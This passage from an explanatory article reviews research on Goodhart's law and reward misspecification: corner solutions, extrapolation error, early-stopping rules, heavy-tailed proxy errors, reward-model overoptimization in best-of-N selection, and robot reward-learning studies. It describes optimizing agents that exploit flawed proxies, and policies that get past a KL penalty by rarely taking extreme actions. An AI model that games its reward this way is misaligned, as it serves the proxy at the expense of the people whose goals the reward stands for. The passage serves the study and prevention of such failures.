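| 15 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 30 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 33.3 | 0.0 |

Between 10 and 20 m/s, the line is always within 0.42 of the true value. If every speed in that range is equally common, the correlation between the two is above 0.99. But an agent that maximizes the line drives at 60 m/s if the car can go that fast, which gives the passenger no value. A different line wouldn't help, because every line that slopes upward is highest at top speed.

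The designer would also have trouble noticing the curve. If the passenger's ratings of similar rides typically vary by about a point, the designer would need around 260 ratings of ordinary driving to distinguish the curvature clearly from noise. A single ride at 50 m/s would reveal it, since the line is 20 points too high there.

How much harm the linear reward does depends on the car's top speed. If the car can reach only 30 m/s, the agent drives at exactly the speed the passenger likes best. If it can reach 45 m/s, the agent drives that fast, and the passenger is no better off than at 15. A stronger engine can therefore make a good reward bad without any change to the reward itself.

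Manheim and Garrabrant call this form of extremal Goodhart *model insufficiency*. A simple formula is close enough in the observed region because the terms it leaves out are small there. They distinguish this from a *change in regime*, where the relationship is different at the extremes. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low once the wind exceeds its range. Enough data from ordinary driving would eventually reveal the curve in the speed example, but the instrument's error would appear only in data from stronger winds.

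The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward model may fit people's observed preferences well, but this doesn't guarantee good results when the reward is optimized, because optimization produces a different policy from the one that generated the data people judged.

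### Extrapolation error and the corner effect

The speed example involves two problems that can occur separately. The agent drives at the car's limit because its reward is linear in speed, and the passenger suffers because the linear reward is wrong at that speed.

To isolate the corner effect, consider again the agent with ten units of effort to divide between x and y. Suppose the true reward is x + 4√y and the proxy is x. The proxy weights x correctly at every value, so extrapolation introduces no error. The agent still chooses (10, 0), which has a true reward of 10, while the best point, (6, 4), has a true reward of 14.

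Extrapolation error can also occur without a corner. Suppose the designer of the speed reward adds v² as a second feature and gets 1.33 + 0.8v − v²/100. This reward fits ordinary driving better than the line did, with an error of at most 0.17. It is highest at 40 m/s, so the agent doesn't drive at its limit of 60 m/s. But the true value at 40 m/s is 13.3, and the passenger would have preferred 30 m/s.

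(Extremal Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, is broad enough to include both problems, since in both the old relationship between proxy and goal breaks down at high scores.)

The two problems have different remedies. A speed limit of 20 m/s removes the extrapolation error, since the agent can't leave the region where the linear reward fits. But the agent will still drive at exactly 20 m/s whenever it can, and sacrifice any feature the reward omits if doing so increases the reward.

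### The path to the corner

Training usually changes an agent's policy gradually, and the early changes are often good for the person. Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope of occupancy measures to explain why later changes may not be. Both the proxy and the true reward are linear on this polytope, so their explanation does not depend on extrapolation error.

They assume that training approximately follows the path of *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. An example is an agent that starts at (2, 2) in the triangle where x + y is at most 10, with 2x + y as the proxy and x + 2y as the true reward.

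Inside the triangle, nothing restricts the agent, so it moves in the direction of the proxy's weights and gains two units of x for every unit of y. This takes it to (6, 4), on the sloping edge. It can't continue in the same direction, but it can still raise the proxy by sliding along the edge toward (10, 0):

| Point | Proxy | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 3) | 11 | 10 |
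| (6, 4) | 16 | 14 |
| (8, 2) | 18 | 12 |
| (10, 0) | 20 | 10 |

The true reward rises until the agent reaches the edge, then falls. Before the edge, the agent increases both features by using spare capacity. After that, gaining a unit of x means giving up a unit of y, which this person values more.

As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first part of the path, through the interior, always raises the true reward. At a boundary, the true reward can start to fall only if that angle is greater than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that boundary. In the triangle, these angles are about 37 and 18 degrees, so the condition is met, and the true reward does fall.

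If the true reward were 3x + y, its angle to the proxy would be only 8 degrees. The true reward would rise from 8 at the start to 22 at the edge and 30 at the corner, so even fully optimizing the proxy would do no harm.

A polytope with many dimensions has many boundaries, so the path may turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. In the triangle, this gain drops from 2.24 to 0.71 at the turn. As the gain drops, the path becomes closer to perpendicular to the proxy, and the true reward can more easily decrease along it. This is how they explain why harm becomes more likely as *optimization pressure* increases, meaning that training selects more strongly for a high proxy score.

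Such falls occurred 19.3% of the time in their experiments, which used grids of various sizes (some with a cliff along one side), random networks of up to 512 states, and branching trees. Each proxy mixed the true reward with a second random reward. The researchers controlled the optimization pressure by varying how much randomness they required in the agent's policy, from an agent that acted at random to one that maximized the proxy.

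Across the 30,400 results, small falls were far more common than large ones. Falls tended to be larger and begin sooner when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider, as the geometry predicts. They were also slightly larger when the agent put more weight on the distant future. The number of states made no clear difference, so these experiments give no reason to think the problem goes away in larger environments, although all those tested were small by practical standards.

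### Stopping before the fall

Neth's suggestion was to stop when the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues have a rule for designers who can't observe the true reward during training, but can put an upper limit θ on the angle between it and the proxy. Training should stop as soon as

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy

The distance is between the occupancy measures of successive policies, and the length of the proxy is the length of its weight vector, ignoring any part that no policy can affect. When the gain falls below this threshold, further training would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy.

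In the triangle, the proxy's weights are 2 and 1, so its length is √5, or about 2.24. If the designer believes the angle is at most 37 degrees, the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the way to the edge, which is above the threshold, but only 0.71 along the edge, which is below it. The agent therefore stops at (6, 4). If the true reward is x + 2y, its value there is 14, the highest on the path.

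But the agent stops at the same point if the true reward is 3x + y. This person gets 22 instead of the 30 they could have had, because the designer guarded against a difference that didn't exist.

The experiments showed the same tradeoff. Early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it gave up about 10% of the true reward in the random networks, 21% in the trees, 30% in plain grids, 41% in grids with a safe path across them, and 44% in grids with a cliff. Losses varied a lot between runs. In the random networks, the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss, and some runs ended with more true reward than they would have without early stopping.

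Even when the true reward would otherwise have fallen, stopping early was not always worth it. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the results for these cases, which suggested that stopping early gave a net benefit only if it prevented a fall of more than about a fifth of the true reward's full range. The line is a rough summary of widely scattered data. Since most falls were small, the rule looks more useful for preventing rare, severe falls than for improving average results. The researchers also recommend it for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

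The rule depends on θ. Training stops too soon if the designer sets θ too high, and the rule may give no protection if they set it too low. In the triangle, setting θ to 15 degrees gives a threshold of 0.58, and the agent moves all the way to (10, 0). Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from the true reward of a few policies if measuring it is possible but takes a lot of resources.

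They also describe a way to avoid giving up the remaining reward. When training reaches the stopping point, the designer gathers more information about the true reward, corrects the proxy, and continues training. They prove that this leads to the best policy if each correction brings the proxy closer to the true reward and the remaining error shrinks to zero.

### When the error is random

Another body of work asks how hard one can safely select on a proxy when its errors are random. In the simplest model,

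proxy = true value + error

where the error is independent of the true value, meaning that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. This describes regressional Goodhart. It seems harmless, because a high score is always some evidence of a high true value if errors follow a bell curve. With other kinds of error, though, very high scores can be almost worthless.

The effect of strong optimization depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, which describes how quickly bigger errors become rarer. Height has a *light* tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a *heavy* tail, and some people have thousands of times the average. Formally, an error X has a heavy tail if, for every positive t, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, which means P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

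Suppose that half of the available options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an option with a particular score is good:

| Proxy score | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 55% |
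| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 50.5% |

(The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. The other two densities are proportional to e^(−|x|) and 1/(1 + x²).)

To score 10, a bad option needs an error of 10 and a good one needs an error of 9. On the bell curve, an error of 9 is more than 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so an option that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With the power law, an error of 9 is only about 1.2 times as likely. A high score is then mainly evidence of a huge error, which a bad option is almost as likely to have as a good one. Under the power law, accepting any option that scores about 2 would therefore give better results than holding out for one that scores 100.

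*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in the first and last columns. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value of the options above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. In this model, the first result, which the paper calls catastrophic, leaves the person no worse off than if they had chosen at random, but they lose everything that moderate selection would have gained.

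El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a similar model to distinguish useless from harmful optimization. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, stricter selection eventually stops improving the true value of the selected options, which they call a *weak* Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, stricter selection first raises that value and then lowers it. Higher scores among the top-scoring options then tend to go with lower true values, which is a *strong* Goodhart's law.

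They derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can be with power-law errors. If the correlation between the proxy and the goal is ρ, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of the options than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest top share that can be picked safely is nearly half of the options, and with a correlation of 0.99 it is 14%. Safely picking the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. The calculation behind this rule is exact only as the errors become very small, so the figure for 0.9 is a loose guide at best. The rule also doesn't apply to bell-curve errors, where stricter selection keeps helping.

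Kwa and colleagues also examine a common safeguard: penalizing a policy for its *KL divergence* from a base policy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They prove that if the base policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time, but very occasionally does something with an enormous proxy reward.

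For example, if the base policy produces some outcome one time in a billion and the agent produces it one time in a thousand, the KL divergence is only about 0.013. The χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use would be about 1,000. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will usually find one.

### When the error depends on the goal

The obvious objection to these results is that a proxy's errors are seldom independent of the true value. In the speed example, the error is the line minus the true value, which works out as

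(v − 10)(v − 20) / 60

The error is systematic because speed determines both the error and the true value. Above 30 m/s, the error rises as the true value falls, so an agent that seeks high scores will favor the situations in which the linear reward is most wrong. An error like this can make strong selection worse than choosing at random, whereas independent errors can at most cancel out the benefits of optimization.

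Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and that several natural ways of weakening the assumption make their positive results false. Their theorem about the KL penalty doesn't assume independence, but their theorems about selection do, and so does their guarantee that light-tailed errors are safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. Strong selection in this case favors the heaviest tail, so the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

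Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two models in which the error and the goal depend on each other. In one, they follow a joint bell curve. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then the expected goal among options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This rises with m whenever the goal varies more than the error, so dependence by itself doesn't cause harm in this model. The formula can be negative if the error varies more than the goal and tends strongly to move in the opposite direction. For instance, it gives −0.25m when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. But the proxy and the goal would then be negatively correlated in ordinary data too, so a designer would have had no reason to choose that proxy.

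Their other model has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is small. Strong selection drives the goal in this model toward 0, its lowest possible value. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. This is one artificial example and doesn't show how real errors behave, but it shows that the weight of the tail isn't enough to predict how strong selection will affect the goal. We also need to know something about when the errors occur.

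A designer who worries about noisy ratings can therefore learn something from the tail of the noise. But the tail results don't help much if the designer has fitted a straight line to a curve, because the designer then needs to know the shape of the curve outside the observed range.

### Measuring the tails of real rewards

Whether real rewards have dangerous tails is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from *reward models*, neural networks that learn from human judgments to score text. Reward models aren't weighted sums of named features, but researchers can easily use them to study strong selection by generating thousands of answers to the same question and scoring them all.

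In an early test, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that were fairly small even for 2024. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the result for one set of random texts was ambiguous. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and the search could cover only a tiny part of all possible text.

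Two papers from October 2026 measure true quality as well as scores by using problems whose answers a computer can check. Both study *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. No training takes place, so changing N is a convenient way to vary optimization pressure. At N = 64, the returned answer comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time.

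Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the effect of increasing N depends on how true quality changes with an answer's rank. If higher-ranked answers are never worse on average, increasing N never hurts. If quality declines near the very top, a large enough N may reduce the quality of the selected answer. When true value stays within fixed limits and errors are independent, the results match the three patterns in the table above: bell-curve errors lead to the best possible value, exponential errors to a plateau, and heavier-tailed errors back to the average.

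They also show that even bell-curve errors can be harmful if they vary more for bad options than for good ones. In the example with good and bad options, suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 for bad options and 1 for good ones. An option with a score of 2 then has a 67% chance of being good, but an option with a score of 4 has only a 14% chance, because 4 is three standard deviations above the average for good options and only two above the average for bad ones.

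In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) found signs of this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Choosing the highest-scoring of a few answers therefore helps, but choosing from very many can select a wrong answer with an unusually high score.

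If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the best wrong answer typically catches up with the best right one at around

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

This number is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose that correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000 answers. It drops to about 260 at 1.3 and about 7 at 1.5. A reward model could therefore be safe in practice or fail almost immediately, depending on a difference that few evaluations would measure.

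The two papers differ on how common such failures are. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on public sets of 32 answers per question, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. They found few failures, all in programming. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy never clearly fell when they gave the reward model both the question and the answer. When they left out the question, accuracy with one reward model peaked at 4 answers per problem and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256. Yano and colleagues think the variation in their scores may mean that failures are frequent. Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of selection, since a pool of 10,000 answers contains far more extreme scores than a pool of 32. But the two papers also used different reward models and problems.

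Both teams propose ways to limit the damage. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores of the answers generated so far, and assume that the curve with the higher average represents the correct answers. If the other curve is wider, they estimate the crossover and stop generating answers there. With one reward model that failed particularly often, this improved accuracy in the cases where ordinary best-of-N got worse, and used fewer answers. The method doesn't suit cases where the two curves are hard to separate or wrong answers score higher on average. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also uses only the scores, estimating how heavy the tail is for each question to decide how strongly to select.

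Gui and colleagues instead check a sample of answers for correctness and measure whether the top-ranked ones are better than average. If they aren't, the method limits N. This requires answers that someone can check, but it doesn't depend on the errors following a particular curve.

Even this check covers only the amount of selection in the sample. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one kind of error was heavy-tailed enough that quality must eventually return to the average, yet quality was still rising at N = 512, the largest number of answers they tried. They therefore advise against assuming that a curve will keep rising beyond the number of answers tested.

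## What happened when robots learned linear rewards from people?

A reward that predicts a person's ordinary choices fairly well can also fail when a physical robot maximizes it. Bıyık and colleagues saw signs of this when they taught a robot a kind of mini-golf. They used Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, and fixed some of its joints so it could vary only the speed and angle of a shot. Ten users each gave eight targets different scores, from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, so it had to learn from the users' choices between pairs of shots.

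Each user answered 50 of these questions in shuffled order. Each of the three learning methods used 15 of the answers. The researchers set aside the other five, which came from randomly chosen questions, to test the methods' predictions. The robot then played the shot that each method rated highest, and the user scored each shot from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good).

One method learned a linear reward:

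R = w1 × speed + w2 × angle

The other two used a *Gaussian process*, a flexible model that assumes similar shots have similar rewards. An answer about one shot mostly changes its estimates for similar shots, so the learned reward can peak anywhere. In the linear model, every answer changes the slope of the reward across the whole range of shots.

### Targets in the middle

The robot hits the ball as hard as it can if the weight on speed is positive, and as gently as it can if the weight is negative. Likewise, it aims as far as possible to one side or the other, depending on the sign of the weight on angle. The best shot is at a corner of the range of speeds and angles, as the corner theorem requires. No choice of weights makes the robot prefer a medium shot straight ahead.

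With other features, such as the squares of speed and angle, a weighted sum could have peaked at a medium shot. The study tested only speed and angle themselves, so its results are about a linear reward over those two features.

### Questions near the edge

The linear method's questions were also about shots near the edge of the robot's range, so it learned little about the middle. Bıyık and colleagues selected questions for the linear method and one of the Gaussian processes by *information gain*, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. The best questions by this measure have answers that are hard for the model to predict but easy for the user to give.

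In a linear model, the predicted answer depends only on the difference between the two shots' features. Suppose the weight on speed is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the noise in the user's choices has a standard deviation of 1. If the shots differ in speed by 0.2, the user will pick the faster one 58% of the time if the weight is 1 and 42% if it is −1, so the answer provides only about 0.02 bits of information about the weight. If the shots differ by 2, the percentages are 98% and 2%, and the answer provides about 0.84 bits.

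Making the two shots more different therefore makes the question more informative, until both shots are at the edge of what the robot can do. In a linear model, a shot halfway between two others is worth the average of the two, so the robot has no reason to ask about the middle. If the user's favorite target is there, these questions are unlikely to reveal it. Fitting a flexible model to the same answers afterward wouldn't help much, since they contain little information about the middle.

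### Equal predictions, unequal shots

The table gives the averages over the ten users, with standard errors:

| Model | Choice of questions | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 74% ± 4 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% ± 6 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear | Most informative | 62% ± 7 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The Gaussian process that chose its own questions did significantly better than either of the others on both measures. The other two predicted the users' choices equally well, but users rated the linear model's shot 1.7 points lower.

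Suppose a robot can hit a ball at any speed from 0 to 10, and the user wants the speed as close as possible to 7. The rule "faster is better" correctly predicts the user's choice for 82% of random pairs of shots. But a robot that maximizes speed hits the ball at 10, and the user would prefer any speed between 4 and 10, which is 60% of the available shots. The rule's mistakes are concentrated among the fastest shots, which are the ones it ranks highest.

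The mini-golf results fit this explanation but don't establish it. With only ten users, the 1.7-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, below the usual threshold of about 2. The same people rated both shots, so a paired test might be more conclusive, but Bıyık and colleagues report no test for this pair. The equal prediction scores are also imprecise because they come from five questions per user.

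The two methods also differed in how they chose their questions. Since nobody tried a linear model with random questions, the lower rating could be due to the linear reward, the questions near the edge, or both. Because users didn't rate a random shot, we can't tell from the study whether learning a linear reward was worse than learning nothing.

### Simulated people

Bıyık and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated people, whose true reward they knew. One test used the Driver scene, which has four features. The other used Tosser, a simulated robot that hits a falling capsule toward one of two baskets. Its two features were how far the capsule travels horizontally and how often it flips. The true reward had randomly chosen coefficients and was either linear or a polynomial with squared terms. The researchers ran each test five times, with up to 200 questions.

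When the true reward was a polynomial, the Gaussian process did better than the linear model, whose accuracy varied greatly from run to run depending on how well a linear function fit. The linear model was faster only when the true reward was linear, so it may have done poorly in mini-golf because what people wanted wasn't linear. Bıyık and colleagues suggest letting the robot estimate from people's answers whether the reward is linear.

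These simulations measured only how well the models predicted choices, so they don't show what would have happened if a robot had maximized the learned rewards. Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, in which the car shuffles back and forth or the robot misses the capsule, so the researchers chose test trajectories that differed from one another by at least a set amount. They warn that a test set with too many dull trajectories can make random questions look as good as carefully chosen ones, or better.

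### Correcting something the robot can't measure

A Gaussian process can represent a curved reward, but only over the features it is given. In mini-golf this was enough, because speed and angle determine where the ball goes. A household robot may have no feature for what its user cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied what such a robot learns when someone tries to correct it.

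They consider a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee and has only one feature, the cup's distance from the table, added up over the whole path. The robot minimizes a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so a positive weight on this feature makes it keep the cup low. When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates the path they wanted by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. A common learning rule then updates the weight:

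new weight = old weight − α × (distance on the corrected path − distance on the planned path)

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. If the person pushes the cup down, the distance falls and the weight rises, as it should. But suppose the person wants the cup upright and twists the robot's hand, which usually also moves the hand a little. If the twist happens to reduce the total distance from 12 to 10, and α is 0.1, then a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.5. The robot now gives more weight to staying near the table, which the person never asked for, and the cup still tilts. If the next twist raises the hand, the weight goes back down. In Bobu and colleagues' example, the robot's path began to oscillate.

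The rule makes this mistake because it assumes that every correction is about a named feature. Bobu and colleagues replace that assumption with an estimate of how well the named features explain a push u. They compare it with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount:

confidence = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ represents how much they mind the effort. If a push has strength 2.1 and a push of strength 2 would have changed the distance to the table by the same amount, the person was probably pushing toward the table. If the push has strength 5, most of the effort must have gone into something else, and the confidence is about 50 times lower. The robot then changes its weights less, or hardly at all.

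Twelve people tried both rules on a real robot arm. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, so that everyone had the same goal.

When the robot had the relevant feature, the two rules did equally well. When it didn't, the usual rule left the robot's feature values significantly further from those of the desired path (p = 0.001), and its weights wandered more along the way. In a questionnaire, participants' answers differed significantly between the rules on unintended changes, but not on whether the robot had understood or completed the task. This makes sense, because the new rule only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing, and a robot with no feature for the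 cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright under either rule.

### Avoiding the laptop by accident

The robot can detect a missing feature only if the named ones poorly explain the person's behavior. In another of Bobu and colleagues' experiments, 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the coffee away from their bodies. The robot had features for smooth, slow movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop, but none for distance to a person.

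From one starting position, none of the features explained the demonstrations, and the robot's confidence was low, as the researchers had hoped. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also stayed well away from the laptop. When the robot learned from one of these paths, it concluded with high confidence that the demonstrator wanted to protect the laptop. Other demonstrators took a direct route that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low again when the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations.

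A robot that has learned to avoid the laptop may behave well while the person and the laptop are on the same side of the table. If someone moves the laptop to the other side, the robot may well swing the coffee toward the person. The correlated proxies in the traffic simulation posed the same danger, but here nobody chose the proxy. Bobu and colleagues point out that adding more features doesn't necessarily help, because a richer set of possible rewards makes it easier to find a wrong explanation that fits.

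In one task from the same experiments, the robot did have the right feature, but people moved less extremely than a linear reward favors. The researchers asked participants to keep the cup close to the table. Since the feature adds up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, the best path by that measure drops straight to the table and then runs just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. The robot treated this as a noisy attempt at the extreme path, and one demonstration wasn't enough to identify the goal clearly. With all 12 demonstrations, it correctly inferred that people cared about the distance to the table, but maximizing the learned reward would still produce the sudden drop that most people had avoided.

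### Features the designer never saw in training

A person can also give a feature the wrong weight because it made no difference when they designed the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only grass, dirt and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalize, and drives straight through it.

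Their proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot assumes that she picked a reward that produces good behavior on the training maps, though she may have made mistakes. It then estimates the probability that her true weights are w:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ is the list of average feature totals that the written reward produces in training, and β is larger the better the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, which corrects for weights that would make any behavior look good.

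Suppose the robot's route in training covers eight squares of dirt, one of grass, one target and no lava. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on w·φ. It has no effect on Z(w) either, since no reward could have led the robot to lava on those maps. A weight of −100 is therefore as consistent with the designer's choice as 0 or 100. The robot updates its beliefs about dirt and grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

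Being uncertain about the weights doesn't change the robot's behavior if it maximizes its average reward over all the weights it considers possible, because this is the same as maximizing a single linear reward with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across a sample of possible weights. Some of those weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

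Planning for the worst case can also lead the robot away from corners. In the triangle where x + y is at most 10, suppose the weights on x and y are either 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The worst-case score is 1 at (10, 0) and 5 at (5, 5), so the robot chooses (5, 5). This can happen because the minimum of several linear rewards is not linear and can peak between corners. But if the possible weights were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49, the robot would still choose (10, 0), because that point is best under both.

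In simulations on grids with 5% lava, robots that used this method avoided the lava much more reliably than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no feature for lava and relied on 50 raw measurements of each square, although all methods did worse when a classifier had first labeled each square as dirt, grass or a target. The designer was simulated too, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes the method assumes.

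The method also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. It would go around a pot of gold for the same reason that it goes around lava, unless it could ask the designer. The method also needs the true reward to be at least roughly linear in the robot's features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would come close to what the designer wants.

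### Teaching a missing feature

A robot that notices a missing feature could ask the person to teach it that feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues have the robot ask for *feature traces* when a correction leads to low confidence, as measured by the estimate described above. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions.

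The robot takes each trace to mean that the feature was stronger at earlier points than at later ones. A trace with 20 points provides 190 pairwise comparisons. A neural network learns to assign values that agree with these comparisons, using the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update that weight.

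The reward is still a weighted sum, but the person has taught the robot how one of its features varies. This can make the behavior less extreme. Because the method assumes that every trace ends where the feature is at its lowest, moving the cup further away does not increase the reward once the cup is at a comfortable distance. A plain distance feature would reward the robot for moving the cup as far as its arm can reach.

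In the researchers' experiments, rewards built this way usually carried over to new situations better than rewards that a neural network learned directly from demonstrations. The advantage was less clear when the features came from novice users, who taught a simulated arm online. The method also requires the person to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it. That is a reasonable assumption about someone who has just corrected the robot, but a feature like slowing down near objects is harder to demonstrate than one like distance.

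Another option is to use no named features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score whole trajectories, so that a person's demonstrations, corrections and preferred trajectories score higher than slightly altered versions of them. Their method learned more accurately than earlier ones, particularly on tasks that the earlier methods' features didn't cover. Bobu and colleagues point out that when a robot learns a reward from raw data, many different rewards fit a few demonstrations, so the robot needs many varied examples to find one that works in new situations.

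### Named but badly taught

Even a robot that has every relevant feature can learn the wrong weights if its teacher focuses on only some of those features. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on avoiding the laptop and forget how close the cup comes to a person. Merker and colleagues call the neglected feature *underspecified* and study how a robot with a linear reward can correct the resulting weights by asking a few questions.

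Their method sorts the features into three groups. For features whose weights the robot learned well from the demonstrations, it keeps the estimates. For underspecified features, it discards the estimated weights and starts again without favoring any value. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight near zero. The robot then asks the user to compare pairs of trajectories, chosen by information gain. Most of the questions are about the underspecified features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

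The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. They used every choice of one or two underspecified features, which gave 20 cases. In each case, they took the 20 trajectories with the highest learned reward from 10,000 new ones and averaged their true reward. This measures the behavior that the learned reward selects, which a test of predictions on random pairs does not.

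The new method improved this measure by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that kept all the weights from the demonstrations. The biggest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions, in a case where the robot had to learn how close to come to a person and whether to point a utensil at them. Much of the gain seems to have come from discarding the misleading weights, because a version that only removed the irrelevant features improved on the standard method by less.

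The robot can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In the simulations, this helped at first when one feature was underspecified, but the results got worse as the robot asked more questions. The answers showed that the feature mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with the others. The method limits the sum of the squared weights to 1, so raising one weight eventually lowers the rest. For example, four weights of 0.5 reach this limit. If one grows to 0.9 and the other three stay equal, those three can be at most about 0.25 each.

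Twelve people then tried the coffee task, in which the distance to the laptop or to the person was underspecified. Each person used four versions of the system, covering every combination of using or omitting the new method and the request to focus on one feature. After ten questions per task, the method and the request had each significantly improved the learned reward. They gave about the same benefit alone and worked best together. The request also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

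The request helped real users, but simulated users did worse with it as the questions went on, possibly because real people find it hard to weigh four features at once and simulated users don't. Some participants did notice the drawback. One wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally. Participants showed no significant preference when they ranked the four versions.

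This study shows that people can help a robot correct weights it learned wrongly from demonstrations. It doesn't test whether a linear reward suits people's own preferences, because the researchers gave the participants four objectives and measured success by a reward that was linear in the robot's features. The researchers also told the system which features were underspecified, and they used a simulated teacher to produce the flawed demonstrations. If the robot had to detect the underspecified features itself, its mistakes would affect the results, as they sometimes did in the simulations.

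Finally, Merker and colleagues had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the original demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to it after ten questions than the new method did. The same happened with the stove, but the paths looked less different than their scores suggested, because the robot measured its distance from the center of the cooktop. It could pass close to the edge of the stove and still score as if it had kept well away.

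## What has happened in driving?

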